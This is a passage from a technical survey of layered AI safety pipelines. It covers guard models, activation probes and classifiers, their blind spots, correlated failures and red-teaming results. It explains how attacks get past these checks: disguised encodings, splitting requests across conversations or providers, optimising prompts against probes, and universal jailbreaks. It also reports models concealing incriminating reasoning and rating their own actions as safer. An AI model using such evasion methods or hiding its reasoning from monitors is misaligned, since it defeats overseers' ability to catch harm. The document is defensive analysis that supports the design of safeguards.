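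Developers can check part of this assumption by having the orchestrator compare the length of what it sent to the detector with the length of what the general model received, and hold back any exchange where the two differ. The comparison would also catch some software bugs. Cunningham and colleagues report that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure produced effective jailbreaks during development, and they recommend testing the whole pipeline end to end as well as the classifier.

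A detector may also be unable to read images and files that the general model accepts. Llama Guard 4 accepts text and images together, whereas AprielGuard reads only text, and ServiceNow lists images and speech as future work. An operator who puts a text-only detector in front of a general model that accepts photographs has to convert each photograph into words or leave it unchecked. A transcription preserves a request written on a sign but loses whatever else the picture shows. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on forbidden requests that combine text and images, but those scores measure whether the model's own answers were safe, so an operator cannot use them to assess how well a detector judges images.

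The detector may also not receive the general model's reasoning. OpenAI's models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which can show how the model understood an ambiguous request when the answer does not. A detector that receives only the prompt and the answer lacks this information. Sending it the reasoning would help, but less than it once did. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra is also better at controlling its reasoning. In tests that gave models an instruction about the form or content of their reasoning, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, for chains of similar length. Suspicious reasoning is still a good reason to raise an alarm, but its absence is only weak evidence that an answer is harmless.

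### Harm spread over conversations and accounts

When a user divides a harmful project among several conversations, the detector can receive each exchange in full and still lack the context that matters. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one remedy, in which a model trained for safety reasoning writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of serious danger. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and gives them to ChatGPT only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. At launch in May, the notes covered suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI said it might later explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

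OpenAI tested the changes on hard cases in which the danger became clear only over time. When the danger emerged across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses increased by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. When it emerged within a single long conversation, the increases were 16% for harm to others and 50% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so it is unclear how many dangerous cases still get an unsafe response. The notes did little harm to ordinary chats, since users in OpenAI's tests had no meaningful preference between chats with them and chats without them.

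The notes narrow the gap by giving the general model what a safety model found earlier. They also introduce a new assumption, that the notes ChatGPT relies on are true. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could make a harmless question look dangerous weeks after the conversation that prompted the note.

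By September, OpenAI was applying the idea more widely. Before Astra's release, the company said it had improved how its safeguards against cyber misuse handle context across conversations. But a detector can link requests only if something identifies them as related. For example, some requests through OpenAI's API carry no lasting conversation identifier, so Astra's separate monitor for unauthorized actions cannot join them into one sequence or automatically pause the conversation.

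Linking conversations also requires storing them, which conflicts with the zero data retention that many businesses want. Under this arrangement, OpenAI does not keep a customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, and that OpenAI's existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction individually.

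In August, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing to close this gap. Automated software examines related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow signal about the type of activity, while OpenAI's staff never see the text. *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), from the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, lists the patterns that the system should detect, including repeated probing of the safeguards and coordination between accounts. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia told CBINEWS that a system must retain some information to detect behavior over time. OpenAI requires customers who combine Private Safety Processing with zero data retention to set up storage that they control, so the history still exists, but the customer holds it.

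Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic had introduced a policy of keeping business customers' history for 30 days if they wanted to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This gives investigators the original text, while OpenAI's approach alerts them but leaves the evidence with the customer. Neither approach would reveal a project that an attacker had split between the two companies' models.

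### How well detectors interpret what they receive

A detector with a complete view can still fail on the second part of the assumption. Guard models are trained mainly for conditions such as English text and short chats, and most of the evidence comes from tests outside those conditions.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) suggests that a guard model may do poorly in a language other than English, even one it can process, because its training included no examples of harmful and harmless text in that language from which to learn the difference. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that every family of models it tested scored highest in English, where OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 score of 97.26. *UbuntuGuard* calls such English scores a deceptive ceiling because the performance does not carry over to languages with little training data.

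In ServiceNow's comparison, Llama Guard 4 caught 97% of 100 English prompts about severe harms, but only 44% of 987 harmful prompts from a collection in eight languages. The two sets differ in more than language, so language alone may not explain the drop. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1, which is one-sixth the size of Llama Guard 4, caught 94% of the second set, so those prompts were not too hard for a smaller detector.

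Developers can largely close the gap by training detectors in the languages concerned. *IndicGuard* (2026) presents a guard model for English and ten Indian languages. On users' prompts, its F1 score was 0.891 in English and about 0.012 lower on average in the other ten. The smallest version of HaloGuard, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored 86.1 out of 100 on prompts in 17 languages. AprielGuard did about as well in seven other languages or regional variants as in English, and slightly worse in Japanese. But the AprielGuard test used machine translations of English examples, so it probably contained little of the slang and local references that native speakers use.

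The general model's refusals also vary by language, and they are not always weaker in languages with little training data. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial general models in ten languages and found that 22 were easier to jailbreak in English than in languages with little training data. An operator therefore cannot predict a pipeline's weakest language from the detector's scores alone. The general model and the detector are most likely to interpret the same text differently in a language that the general model handles fluently and the detector does not.

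Length has a similar effect even when nothing has been cut. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. ServiceNow tested AprielGuard on 282 texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, half of them with harmful material inserted at different depths. The detector caught 96% of the unsafe texts when it classified them immediately, but only 78% when it wrote out its reasons first. ServiceNow had trained AprielGuard on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, so this result does not show how other detectors would perform. Anthropic tested its probe on stored attacks only up to 20,000 tokens long.

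The detectors' performance fell most when the domain changed. ServiceNow built a test from records of AI agents at work, including their plans, tool calls and intermediate results, and compared how the detectors performed on it and on public tests of chat content.

| Detector | Recall on chat content | False-alarm rate on chat content | Recall on agent records | False-alarm rate on agent records |
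|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion parameters | 67% | 6% | 21% | 32% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion, strict setting | 94% | 18% | 25% | 2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8 billion | 90% | 15% | 28% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 86% | 14% | 46% | 2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5 billion | 86% | 13% | 86% | 83% |
| AprielGuard, 8 billion | 89% | 11% | 77% | 2% |

Qwen3Guard caught 94% of harmful chat content but only a quarter of the harmful agent records. The smaller Granite Guardian seems to have kept its recall, but it also flagged 83% of the harmless records, so its flags carried almost no information. AprielGuard did best, but its developers wrote the test and had trained it on similar records. Its lead may shrink on other tests, though the other detectors' losses are harder to dismiss. An operator who relied on chat scores to choose one of those detectors for an agent would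 have had no warning of the drop. Some of the records ran to 32,000 tokens, so length may explain part of it.

### Whether a small detector can judge a stronger model

To save compute, developers usually make detectors much smaller than the general models they guard. The general model may therefore be able to decode or write things that its detector cannot follow. Defenders of small detectors reply that recognizing harmful content is easier than producing it, so a detector need not be able to plan a chemical synthesis to recognize instructions for one.

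Anthropic's experiments support the reply. The exchange classifier that guarded Claude Opus 4 was a version of Haiku 3.5, a much smaller and older model, and paid attackers found only two high-risk vulnerabilities in it. A larger model can also label a detector's training data. Anthropic trained its probe on labels from a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4, so that model's judgments had to be computed only once.

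Size is also a poor predictor of accuracy among detectors. Narrow training can make up for a lack of size, but only on the task it covers. In public tests, Llama Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million parameters, caught 77% of jailbreaks and similar attacks, while gpt-oss-safeguard, which is more than 200 times as large, caught 44%. The smaller detector raised more false alarms, 17% against 1%, and caught only 2% of ordinary harmful content, which it was not designed to find.

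The reply is weaker where recognizing harm takes expert knowledge. Deciding whether advice on growing a virus would rescue a failing experiment may take nearly as much virology as giving the advice, even though anyone can recognize the topic. The graders in Anthropic's tests had a checklist made from an unguarded model's answer, while a live detector has no such checklist. Developers can avoid the hard judgment by blocking a broader class of answers that is easier to recognize, but they would then refuse more legitimate scientists.

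The detector is also weaker when the text is in a form that only the general model can read. But the disguise makes the general model perform worse too, because it has to work through it. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult multiple-choice science questions under two attacks that disguise requests and answers. It scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other, so an attacker who got past the detector in this way would have received much worse advice. However, the researchers expect attackers to find other disguises that preserve more of the model's ability. More capable general models may also lose less accuracy under the same disguise. If so, a detector that was adequate for one general model could be inadequate for its successor.

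Developers can respond by rebuilding the detector on a newer small model, as Anthropic did when it moved from Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5. They can also use a probe, which draws on the general model's interpretation of the text by using its activations. If the general model has decoded a disguised request in order to answer it, the activations may reflect the meaning even though the words do not. On stored attacks, Anthropic's probe did almost as well as the classifier built on Haiku 4.5. However, a probe has access only to the conversation the general model is processing, so it cannot connect a request with what the same person asked in an earlier conversation.

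## Whether the two components fail independently

A probe that uses the general model's interpretation of a request may inherit that model's mistakes, and other detectors can share those mistakes for other reasons. Shared mistakes matter because a detector prevents harm only on requests that the general model gets wrong. Testing each component alone does not show how well the detector does on those requests.

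### What a second layer adds

The case for layers assumes that the general model wrongly complies with some share of harmful requests, that the detector misses some share of them, that a harmful answer gets out only if both components fail on the same request, and that these failures are independent. Independence means that the detector is no more likely to miss a request that the general model gets wrong than any other harmful request. Developers can measure the two error rates, and an orchestrator that blocks on every alarm ensures that both components must fail before a harmful answer gets out, but nothing in the pipeline ensures that the failures are independent.

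Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the general model might wrongly comply with 50 (5%) and the detector might miss 100 (10%). If the failures are independent, the detector misses 10% of the 50, so five harmful answers get out (0.5%). But if the detector misses 30 of the 50 and 70 of the 950 requests that the general model refuses, 30 harmful answers get out (3%), which is six times as many, even though each component's error rate is the same as before.

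In general, if p is the general model's failure rate, q is the detector's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of failure,

joint failure = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The correlation is zero when the failures are independent and rises as they coincide more often. In the example, pq is 0.005 and the square root is about 0.065, so a joint failure rate of 0.03 means a correlation of about 0.38. Joint failure can't exceed the smaller of p and q, here 5%, because the components can't fail together more often than the better one fails. At that limit, the detector catches nothing that the general model got wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the same pair of error rates to show that joint failure can vary tenfold while each component's accuracy stays fixed. The correlation can also be negative, for example if developers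 train the detector on the requests their general model gets wrong.

Even with a correlation of 0.38, the detector cuts the harmful answers from 50 to 30, but developers who had multiplied the two error rates would have expected five. They can avoid this mistake by attacking the general model with the detector off, collecting the requests it wrongly answers, and measuring the detector's miss rate on those requests alone.

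Failures can coincide even when neither component affects the other, because some requests are hard for both. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 requests are plain and 100 are disguised. The general model complies with 1% of the plain requests and 41% of the disguised ones, while the detector misses 4% and 64%. The overall rates are still 5% and 10%. Even if the failures are independent within each group, about 27 harmful answers get past both components, nearly all of them in response to disguised requests.

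### When any component can block and when all must agree

In these examples, either component can stop an answer, so adding a component can reduce misses but not increase them. It can also add false alarms. If the general model refuses 1% of harmless requests and the detector flags 2%, the pipeline turns away between 2% and 3%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Overlap therefore reduces false alarms, but on harmful requests it increases misses, because a harmful answer gets through only when both components miss it.

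A cascade that blocks only when both stages raise an alarm loses recall at each stage. Suppose the first stage has 98% recall and the second flags 95% of the harmful exchanges that reach it. Of 1,000 harmful exchanges, the first stage misses 20 and the second misses 49 of the remaining 980. The cascade catches 931, so its recall is 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1%, lower than that of either stage. The second stage can't recover the first stage's 20 misses because it never receives them. But the cascade raises fewer false alarms, because it blocks a harmless exchange only if both stages wrongly flag it.

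That calculation doesn't assume independence, because the 95% refers to exchanges the first stage has flagged. If the developers had measured the second stage's 95% on all harmful exchanges, the cascade's recall could be anywhere from 93% to 95%.

Most deployed pipelines use both rules. An attacker has to defeat both the general model and the detector, but can defeat a cascaded detector by getting past any one of its stages. With the cascade's 6.9% miss rate and a general model that fails on 5% of harmful requests, joint failure would be about 0.35% if the two fail independently and could be as high as 5% if they don't.

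With three or more components, pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them fail together. If three detectors each miss half of a set of attacks, and every pair's misses are statistically independent, the share that all three miss could still be anything from zero to a quarter. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 17 language models were all wrong on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about two and a half times as often as a statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted. It also reports that for each of the 130 graduate-level science questions that a group of 52 models had all answered, at least one model was right. Developers therefore have to measure joint failure directly, and for each kind of content.

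### Why one request can defeat both components

Companies often build a detector by fine-tuning a smaller model from the same family as the general model, as Anthropic does with Claude Haiku. Models from one company have probably learned from much of the same text, so if that text contains little about an obscure toxin, both components may fail to recognize it.

Fine-tuning can also introduce shared errors. If one model labels the training data for several detectors and consistently mislabels some kind of exchange, all of them learn the mistake. Gaps in the policy used to create training data can also lead to shared errors. Anthropic generates training data for its classifiers from a "constitution", a written set of rules for what is allowed and forbidden. If a company trained both its general model and its detector under a policy that omitted a dangerous technique, neither would have learned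 to stop it. A test graded under the same policy wouldn't count failures to stop that technique as errors, so the measured correlation between the two components' errors could be low even though both had the same gap.

Attackers cause joint failures differently, by looking for requests that defeat both components and discarding the rest. A correlation between failures measured on ordinary harmful requests may not hold for the requests attackers keep. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found in *STACK* that a pipeline that holds up in standard tests can still fail often against attackers who account for its layers.

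### How often language models make the same mistakes

Most measurements of shared error come from question answering and grading, not moderation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase.

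These agreement rates can't be used directly in the joint-failure formula, which requires the rate at which two models are wrong on the same item. Two detectors that can answer only "safe" or "unsafe" always agree when both are wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation that the formula uses. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, almost the same as in the worked example. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of independent votes:

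effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. The sample deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and the judges were wrong about a third of the time. A good detector should make far fewer mistakes on clear cases.

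One response is to buy the detector from a different company. Gorbett and colleagues tested a version of this idea with 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. They used probes to read each model's judgment and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, the correlation also fell, but shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

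The formula shows that the gain was so small because correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors. The rest came from the models' individual error rates. Improving accuracy had more effect. Reading the models' judgments with probes instead of from their text output reduced shared errors from 13.3% to 9.1%, although the probes' errors were at least as correlated (0.28 against 0.25). Nearly all of the improvement came from pq, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%.

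Correlation matters more when both components are already accurate, because pq shrinks quickly as error rates fall. With error rates of 5% and 10%, a correlation of 0.28 would give a joint failure rate of about 2.3%, of which only 0.5 percentage points would come from pq. A team with a poor detector should therefore improve the detector's accuracy first, while a team whose two components already do well has more to gain from making their failures less correlated.

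### Judging output from the same family

An output or exchange classifier also has to judge the general model's writing, and a detector from the same family might be more lenient. The closest evidence comes from models that compare the quality of answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) collected 9,312 such judgments from Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models. It compared how much support each family's answers received from different judges, because a family that writes better answers should get more support from all of them. Judges from the same family gave 6.7 percentage points more support than judges from other families, with a range of 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families.

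Familiarity may explain much of this preference. Judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and when Awuni and colleagues adjusted for predictability, the estimated family effect fell by 61%. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to score answers from their own families higher after controlling for quality, but Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower. Shared mistakes can produce a similar effect without any preference for style. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer correct when it would have made the same mistake.

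A preference between two acceptable answers doesn't necessarily carry over to a verdict on harm. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) measured judgments of safety, which are closer to moderation. Models rated an action as safer when they believed they had taken it than when they saw the same action without that attribution. The effect was strongest for actions they had just generated. This is a reason not to have the general model approve its own answer in the same conversation. A separate detector avoids part of the problem, even if it is built on the same base model, because the orchestrator can present the answer without attribution.

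### A test on stacked safeguards

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested directly whether safeguards fail independently. They added seven safeguards to Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 with weak refusals. Five were detectors: a guard model, two probes and two simple filters that flag unusual text. The other two changed how the model received its prompt. Automated attackers then tried to make the model answer 100 harmful requests.

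Two safeguards can "fail together" in three senses, which Alotaibi and Ahmed measured separately:

- The same harmful requests get past both when an attacker tailors a separate prompt to each safeguard.
- Both let the same prompt through, which is the case that the joint-failure formula describes.
- An attacker gets through the assembled stack, which is what matters to an operator.

With tailored prompts, the correlations between safeguards other than the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. No pair clearly exceeded 0.62, the correlation between two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguards, so these figures are weaker evidence of shared weaknesses than they appear. Differences in how easily each answer could be obtained from the unprotected model accounted for 71% of the association, so most of the correlation seems to have arisen as in the example of plain and disguised requests.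 On Llama 2, an equally small model that refuses much more often, these differences accounted for only 34%.

When every safeguard received the same prompts, two of the filters and probes had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any of the 800 attack prompts, so both passed on whatever the model wrote. A high correlation can therefore mean that two detectors are inactive at their current thresholds, rather than that they share a subtle blind spot. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend running the unprotected model on the same prompts to check for this.

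The safeguards did worse together than separate tests predicted. Without the guard model, attacks on the other six combined succeeded 57% of the time, but only 47% of requests had got past all six when each was tested separately. The 47% figure already accounts for overlapping failures, so the extra successes came from the way the safeguards worked in combination. The six together still did better than the best one alone, which let through 65%.

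About 2% of attacks succeeded against the seven-layer stack that included the guard model, compared with 3% against the guard model alone, so the guard model provided nearly all the protection. It was weaker against a different automated attacker, which got past it 19% of the time while trying about a thirtieth as many prompts.

False alarms added up, as they do whenever any one component can block. When the researchers tested the safeguards separately on 100 harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones, at least one safeguard led to a refusal on 60. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. These rates shouldn't be applied to current services, which use much stronger models. But on both harmful and harmless prompts, the separate tests overestimated how well the stack performed.

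### Training the components apart

OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra to respond safely to requests that could enable biological misuse, and trains the classifiers separately "to decorrelate our safeguards". Separate training makes it less likely that one faulty dataset or labeler will affect both components. They can still make the same errors if they follow the same policy or come from models with similar backgrounds. OpenAI doesn't report how correlated the two components' failures are, so the effect of training them separately is unknown.

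OpenAI's separate figures still limit how often both components could have failed together, because that rate can't exceed the general model's own failure rate. On a fixed set of jailbreak attempts involving high-risk biology, with the production safeguards off, Astra refused 97.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. Even if the classifiers had missed every attempt that Astra missed, joint failure on this set could not have exceeded 2.7%. With Sol, the classifiers would have had to stop the remaining 94.2%. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. To test whether the improvement carried over to new attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model that it hadn't used to generate Astra's training data.

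For cybersecurity, OpenAI reports that refusals on its jailbreak tests rose from 59% with Sol to 91.5% with Astra. By the same reasoning, the model and the classifiers could both fail on as many as 8.5% of those tests, so it matters more there whether they fail independently.

### Combining detectors that work differently

Developers can also choose detectors that use different information. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two text classifiers, one built on Haiku 4.5 and the other on a model about a third of that size. For each pair, they calculated the rank correlation, a measure of how similarly two detectors rank a set of jailbreak attempts by suspiciousness. The probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less than the two text classifiers did, although all three were trained on the same pool of exchanges.

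Combining the detectors' scores worked best when the detectors differed in this way. The probe and the Haiku classifier together had the lowest attack success rate, well below either alone, and weighting their scores equally was close to the best choice. Combining the two text classifiers used more compute and gave only a modest improvement. The researchers chose each pair's weights on the same attacks they used for the comparison, so every combination probably looked slightly better than it would on new attacks.

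Low agreement is not an advantage by itself, since a detector that returned random scores would also show low agreement. It helped here because the probe was almost as accurate as the Haiku classifier. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found a similar benefit even when the text classifier was less accurate than the probe, and concluded that the two make different types of errors.

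Gorbett and colleagues found that the errors of probes on two different models are as correlated as those in text output. This doesn't conflict with Cunningham and colleagues' results, which come from comparing a probe with a text classifier.

### How independent a probe can be

Whether a probe fails independently of the general model it guards probably depends on why the general model fails. Sometimes a jailbreak gets the model to comply even though its activations still carry signs of harm, and the probe can catch what refusal training didn't stop. In other cases, the model doesn't recognize the danger at all, perhaps because its training data never linked a chemical to a weapon. Its activations may then contain nothing for the probe to find, while a text classifier with better training on that subject could still flag the text. Low agreement between a probe and a text classifier therefore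 doesn't show that the probe is independent of the general model.

An attacker can also change the activations. In the experiment by Alotaibi and Ahmed, a probe on one of Vicuna's middle layers blocked 89 of 100 harmful requests in their plain form. An automated attacker that could check prompts against the probe then rewrote the requests, and the probe blocked none of 300 attempts. It scored the rewritten prompts' activations as harmless, and many of those prompts still produced harmful answers, so the same change to the input defeated both the probe and the model.

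On Llama 2, a similar probe blocked a much higher share of such attempts, 48 of 100, but the attack had succeeded on only one of those 48 requests without any safeguards. The probe was mostly blocking requests that the general model would have refused anyway, so its block rate was a poor measure of how much harm it prevented.

Anthropic's probe should be harder to evade, because it monitors the answer as well as the prompt and attackers who use Claude through an ordinary account can't inspect its activations. But an attacker who keeps the probe's score below the threshold also avoids the text classifier. The combination therefore protects best against attacks that the probe at least partly detects.

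### Red-teaming the cascade and the production design

Anthropic's paid attackers tested both the production design and an earlier cascade of two exchange classifiers that the company had trained in the same way. In the earlier cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the larger classifier's threshold so that, on its own, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and set the smaller one's low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's internal tests. An attack that the smaller classifier missed could not be caught later, so its threshold favored recall over precision.

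| | Two exchange classifiers | Production design |
|---|---|---|
| General model guarded | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| First stage | Language model about a third the size of Haiku 4.5 | Probe |
| Attack attempts | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 5 | 1 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | 0.0088 | 0.0051 |
| Time to find a vulnerability | 33 hours on average | 30 hours |
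| Relative compute (older input and output classifiers = 100) | 27.8 | 3.5 |
| Share of live queries refused | 0.036% | 0.050% |

The production design had the lowest vulnerability rate of the four systems in the paper, including the two without a cascade. But a single vulnerability is weak evidence that it was stronger than the earlier cascade. If the two were equally strong and discoveries were independent, a result at least this favorable to the production design would occur about half the time. The saving in compute is much clearer, and the tests showed no sign that Anthropic weakened protection to achieve it.

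The low rate of joint failure across 569,000 attempts is a poor measure of what the strongest attackers can do, because most of those attempts came from people who never found a method that reliably defeats both components. Experts outside the bounty program found such a method for the earlier cascade. Their universal jailbreaks had to get past both Claude Opus 4's own refusals and the cascade on question after question.

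## What a detector's verdict means to the component that receives it

Harmful content can get through even when the detector recognizes it, if the orchestrator misreads the verdict. Suppose a detector returns "unsafe, category 4, score 0.71". The orchestrator treats "unsafe" as a breach of the service's rules, looks up category 4 in a table to choose an action, and compares 0.71 with a threshold. The message doesn't include the policy behind "unsafe", the list that category 4 comes from, or the scale of the score. The orchestrator assumes that the detector uses the same policy, list, and scale as it does (the agreed-meaning assumption).

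### Whose policy "unsafe" refers to

Many guard models are trained on a taxonomy, which is a fixed list of harm categories with definitions. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reproduces the taxonomy of Llama Guard 3 Vision, in which category 4 is child sexual exploitation. A service might send everything in that category to specialists who report it to the police. If its developers replace the detector and forget to update the category numbers in the routing rules, the specialists will receive whatever content the new detector puts in its own category 4, and real exploitation cases may go elsewhere under another number.

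A "safe" verdict is just as easy to misread, because it means only that the content fits none of the detector's listed harms. According to *AprielGuard*, Google's ShieldGemma covers four: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. Llama Guard 3 Vision also has categories for defamation, privacy and specialized advice. An operator who switched from Llama Guard 3 Vision to ShieldGemma would stop checking for defamation without seeing any error.

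Different taxonomies also make detectors hard to compare. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) treats the differences as too large for a head-to-head score. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which presents a Polish detector, cautions against overstating the problem. A common workaround is to judge each item by the test set's taxonomy, whatever taxonomy the detector uses. On Polish texts, the one-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 7.82%, so more than 92% of its flags were wrong. Different definitions are unlikely to explain so many errors.

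The general model learns its own policy in training, and that policy may not match the detector's. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used material that its researchers believed needed little or no moderation. OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged 2.4% of responses, while GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. Components from the same company can therefore apply different standards.

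### Detectors that read the policy at run time

The operator supplies the definitions that a safety reasoner applies. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) tells developers to put the policy in the system message, which is reserved for the operator's instructions, and the content to be judged in the user message. The policy should include instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate it, and borderline examples. The model reasons through the policy in a separate channel, then returns a label in the form the policy specifies, which can be as short as 0 or 1. In early tests, policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best, although the model could handle about 10,000.

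Some detectors have built-in categories and also accept a custom policy. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes one with 13 core harm categories. Llama Guard 4 can also take an operator's categories, but *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) explains that the model applies its own policy unless the operator overrides it through a special setting. An operator who missed that setting would receive well-formed verdicts based on Meta's policy instead of their own.

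A detector can misapply the policy it is given. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the model received several policies at once and had to classify each text correctly under all of them. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b did so for 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking, a much more general model, and 52.2% for OpenAI's internal safety reasoner. An error on any one policy counts as a failure for the whole text, so a detector that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would be right on all five only 47% of the time if its errors were independent.

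In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors could name every rule a conversation broke. They wrote policies at three levels of difficulty for 1,000 conversations. The first level had about 16 independent rules per policy. The second added exceptions and conditions, such as a rule that applies only if the user mentions a deadline. The third used invented concepts in similarly structured rules, so a model couldn't rely on prior knowledge of safety.

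| Share of cases with exactly the right set of broken rules | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The average conversation broke about six rules. A detector that found five of them would fail this test but still give an orchestrator good reason to block. The scores matter most to a pipeline that chooses its action according to which rule was broken. Judging one rule at a time helped gpt-oss-safeguard greatly at the second level, but it requires a separate call for each of about 29 rules. The researchers had also already grouped each rule with the context it needed, and an operator with a long policy would have to do the same.

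A detector may also fall back on the idea of harm it learned in training. Li and colleagues found that DynaGuard often kept its verdict after they deleted the rule behind it. They also found that models reasoning freely tend to skim the policy, so they trained their own detector to follow a fixed sequence of steps and finish with a short string naming the violated rule.

### How much the verdict depends on the wording

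In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave language models a policy and asked them to judge records of AI agents' actions. Four smaller models, of the kind developers use for routine screening, often disagreed, with pairs of models giving the same verdict on 63% to 88% of records. These figures probably understate agreement on ordinary cases, because the researchers deliberately included many ambiguous records.

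They then reworded the policy, and three human annotators had to confirm that its meaning hadn't changed. To separate the effect of wording from noise, they ran the same prompt three times. Repetition alone changed between 0.7% and 6.8% of verdicts. Moving exceptions from the middle of the policy to a section at the front changed up to 9.1% more. Adding irrelevant details, such as version numbers, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe.

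Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of the models' verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, responded in the same way, but rewording a policy without changing its meaning had no effect on its verdicts beyond their normal random variation. More capable detectors may therefore be less sensitive to wording, though one large model is weak evidence. Of the four smaller models, GPT-5.4 mini was the least affected by rewording under one policy and the most affected under another, so operators need to test detectors on their own rules. Otherwise, someone who tidies up a policy document may change the detector's behavior without meaning to change any rule.

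### What a score of 0.71 measures

A score can be the probability that the content breaks a rule, the severity of the harm, or the detector's confidence in its label. If the score is confidence, "safe, 0.98" means the detector is almost certain the content is harmless, and an orchestrator that treats 0.98 as the probability of harm will block it. Severity also differs from probability, since a vague threat of mass murder may be severe even if it probably doesn't break a rule, while a mild insult may be a certain but minor violation.

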